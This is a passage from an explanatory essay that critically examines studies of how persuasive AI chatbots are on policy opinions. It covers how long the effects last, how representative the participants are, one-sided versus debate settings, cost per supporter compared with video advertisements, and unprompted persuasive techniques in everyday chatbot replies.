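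Participants may also guess that the researchers hope to change their minds, and answer to please them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only trying to please would not still hold the new opinion months later. In their follow-up survey, AI's effect and its lead over human persuaders were both below 2 points but still statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of both the chatbot's and the teacher's effect remained after five weeks. But lasting effects only show that part of the initial change was genuine. The rest may have been politeness, or real persuasion that wore off. The donations are stronger evidence because pleasing the researchers cost participants money, though only pennies.

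The participants were volunteers, mostly from survey websites, who may enjoy discussion more than other people. AI's advantage over human persuaders in the policy conversations was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined, and it also appeared in participants' first sessions. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to one unusual group or to experienced participants, but it is little evidence about people who would never join such a study. When Chen and colleagues recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, the conversations suggested that these recruits were less willing than survey workers to engage with the chatbot.

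The human persuaders were strangers. That is a reasonable comparison for canvassing and fundraising, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to grow more persuasive, too, as users come to trust them and form attachments to them. One conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot cannot measure that effect.

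Nearly all the AI persuaders used text. People may be more persuasive when others can see and hear them, but when the video experiments compared a text chatbot with a person on screen, the person did only about as well. The person in a video cannot reply, so a live conversation by video or in person might have favoured people more. Text is still an important medium, and campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

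The hardest objection to answer is that the people being persuaded heard only one side. In an election, they would also hear from the opposing campaign, which might have its own chatbot. In the Oxford-style debates, where an opponent could reply, Llama 3.1 won only about half the time, though it was also an older model. An opponent can also attack the source instead of the argument. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, AI is less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased.

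That paper adds that earlier experiments took place before AI became a partisan issue. Most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about the political leanings of language models. This may change, since Donald Trump and Elon Musk have both accused AI models of being "woke". The only reply to this objection is that the experiments measure the effect of one conversation by itself, and many people talk to a chatbot without anyone arguing back.

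### From one conversation to influence at scale

The researchers arranged for every participant in these experiments to encounter a persuader. Outside a study, a persuader's total influence also depends on how many people it reaches. Ben Tappin, who worked on the experiments with experts, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

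Chen and colleagues tried to measure the cost of reaching people. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per conversation from $3.68 to $2.64, and recruiting on Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation. If each conversation has the same lasting effect as in the first experiment, about 5 percentage points more support for the policy, 20 conversations would gain one supporter. Each supporter would then cost $48 to $74, compared with an estimated $100 through YouTube video advertisements.

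The comparison between chatbots and video advertisements depends almost entirely on how much of each one's effect in a survey is assumed to remain outside it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would remain when it ran as an advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisements, but assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

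At $50 per thousand views, an advertisement costs 5 cents per view. If a share *x* of the 5-point effect remains, the cost per supporter is

$0.05 / (0.05 × *x*) = $1 / *x*

With *x* at 1%, this gives $100. With the experts' median of 14%, it gives about $7, far less than the chatbots cost. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per supporter. Chatbots are cheaper than advertisements only if advertisements lose about 98% or more of their effect while chatbots lose none. The researchers acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbots' effect.

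Chatbots were also hard to scale up. The advertisement that offered payment reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. One month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters at the 1% rate, or about 290,000 at the 14% rate.

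No one needs to recruit an audience for a chatbot that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Most of these people want information or advice rather than a debate, so the results of experiments with a model instructed to persuade may not apply to them.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in such everyday exchanges. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and simulated conversations about them with five models that were not instructed to persuade. At least one technique appeared in all but three of 7,657 AI replies, and in 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied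 more on negative emotions and personal testimony.

These percentages do not show that everyday chatbots change minds, because the users were simulated and had no opinions to measure. Another AI model classified the replies, and Poungpeth and colleagues counted logic and encouragement as persuasive techniques, so almost any helpful answer would qualify.

An experiment at Yale did measure opinions. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political views, although nobody had designed the summaries to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the shifts as subtle and possible even when the summaries are accurate. A subtle effect could matter if it reaches millions of people who never chose to hear an argument. The companies that build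 the models have more control over the direction of this influence than any campaign does.

The net effect also depends on what the conversation replaces. In the experiment with canvassers, AI changed policy opinions by about 12.8 points, and the canvassers changed them by 6.9. A campaign that used AI instead of canvassers for the same conversations would gain 5.9 points per person, while one that used AI to contact people whom nobody would otherwise have approached would gain the full 12.8, at least at first. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on how often AI conversations replace other persuasion rather than add to it.
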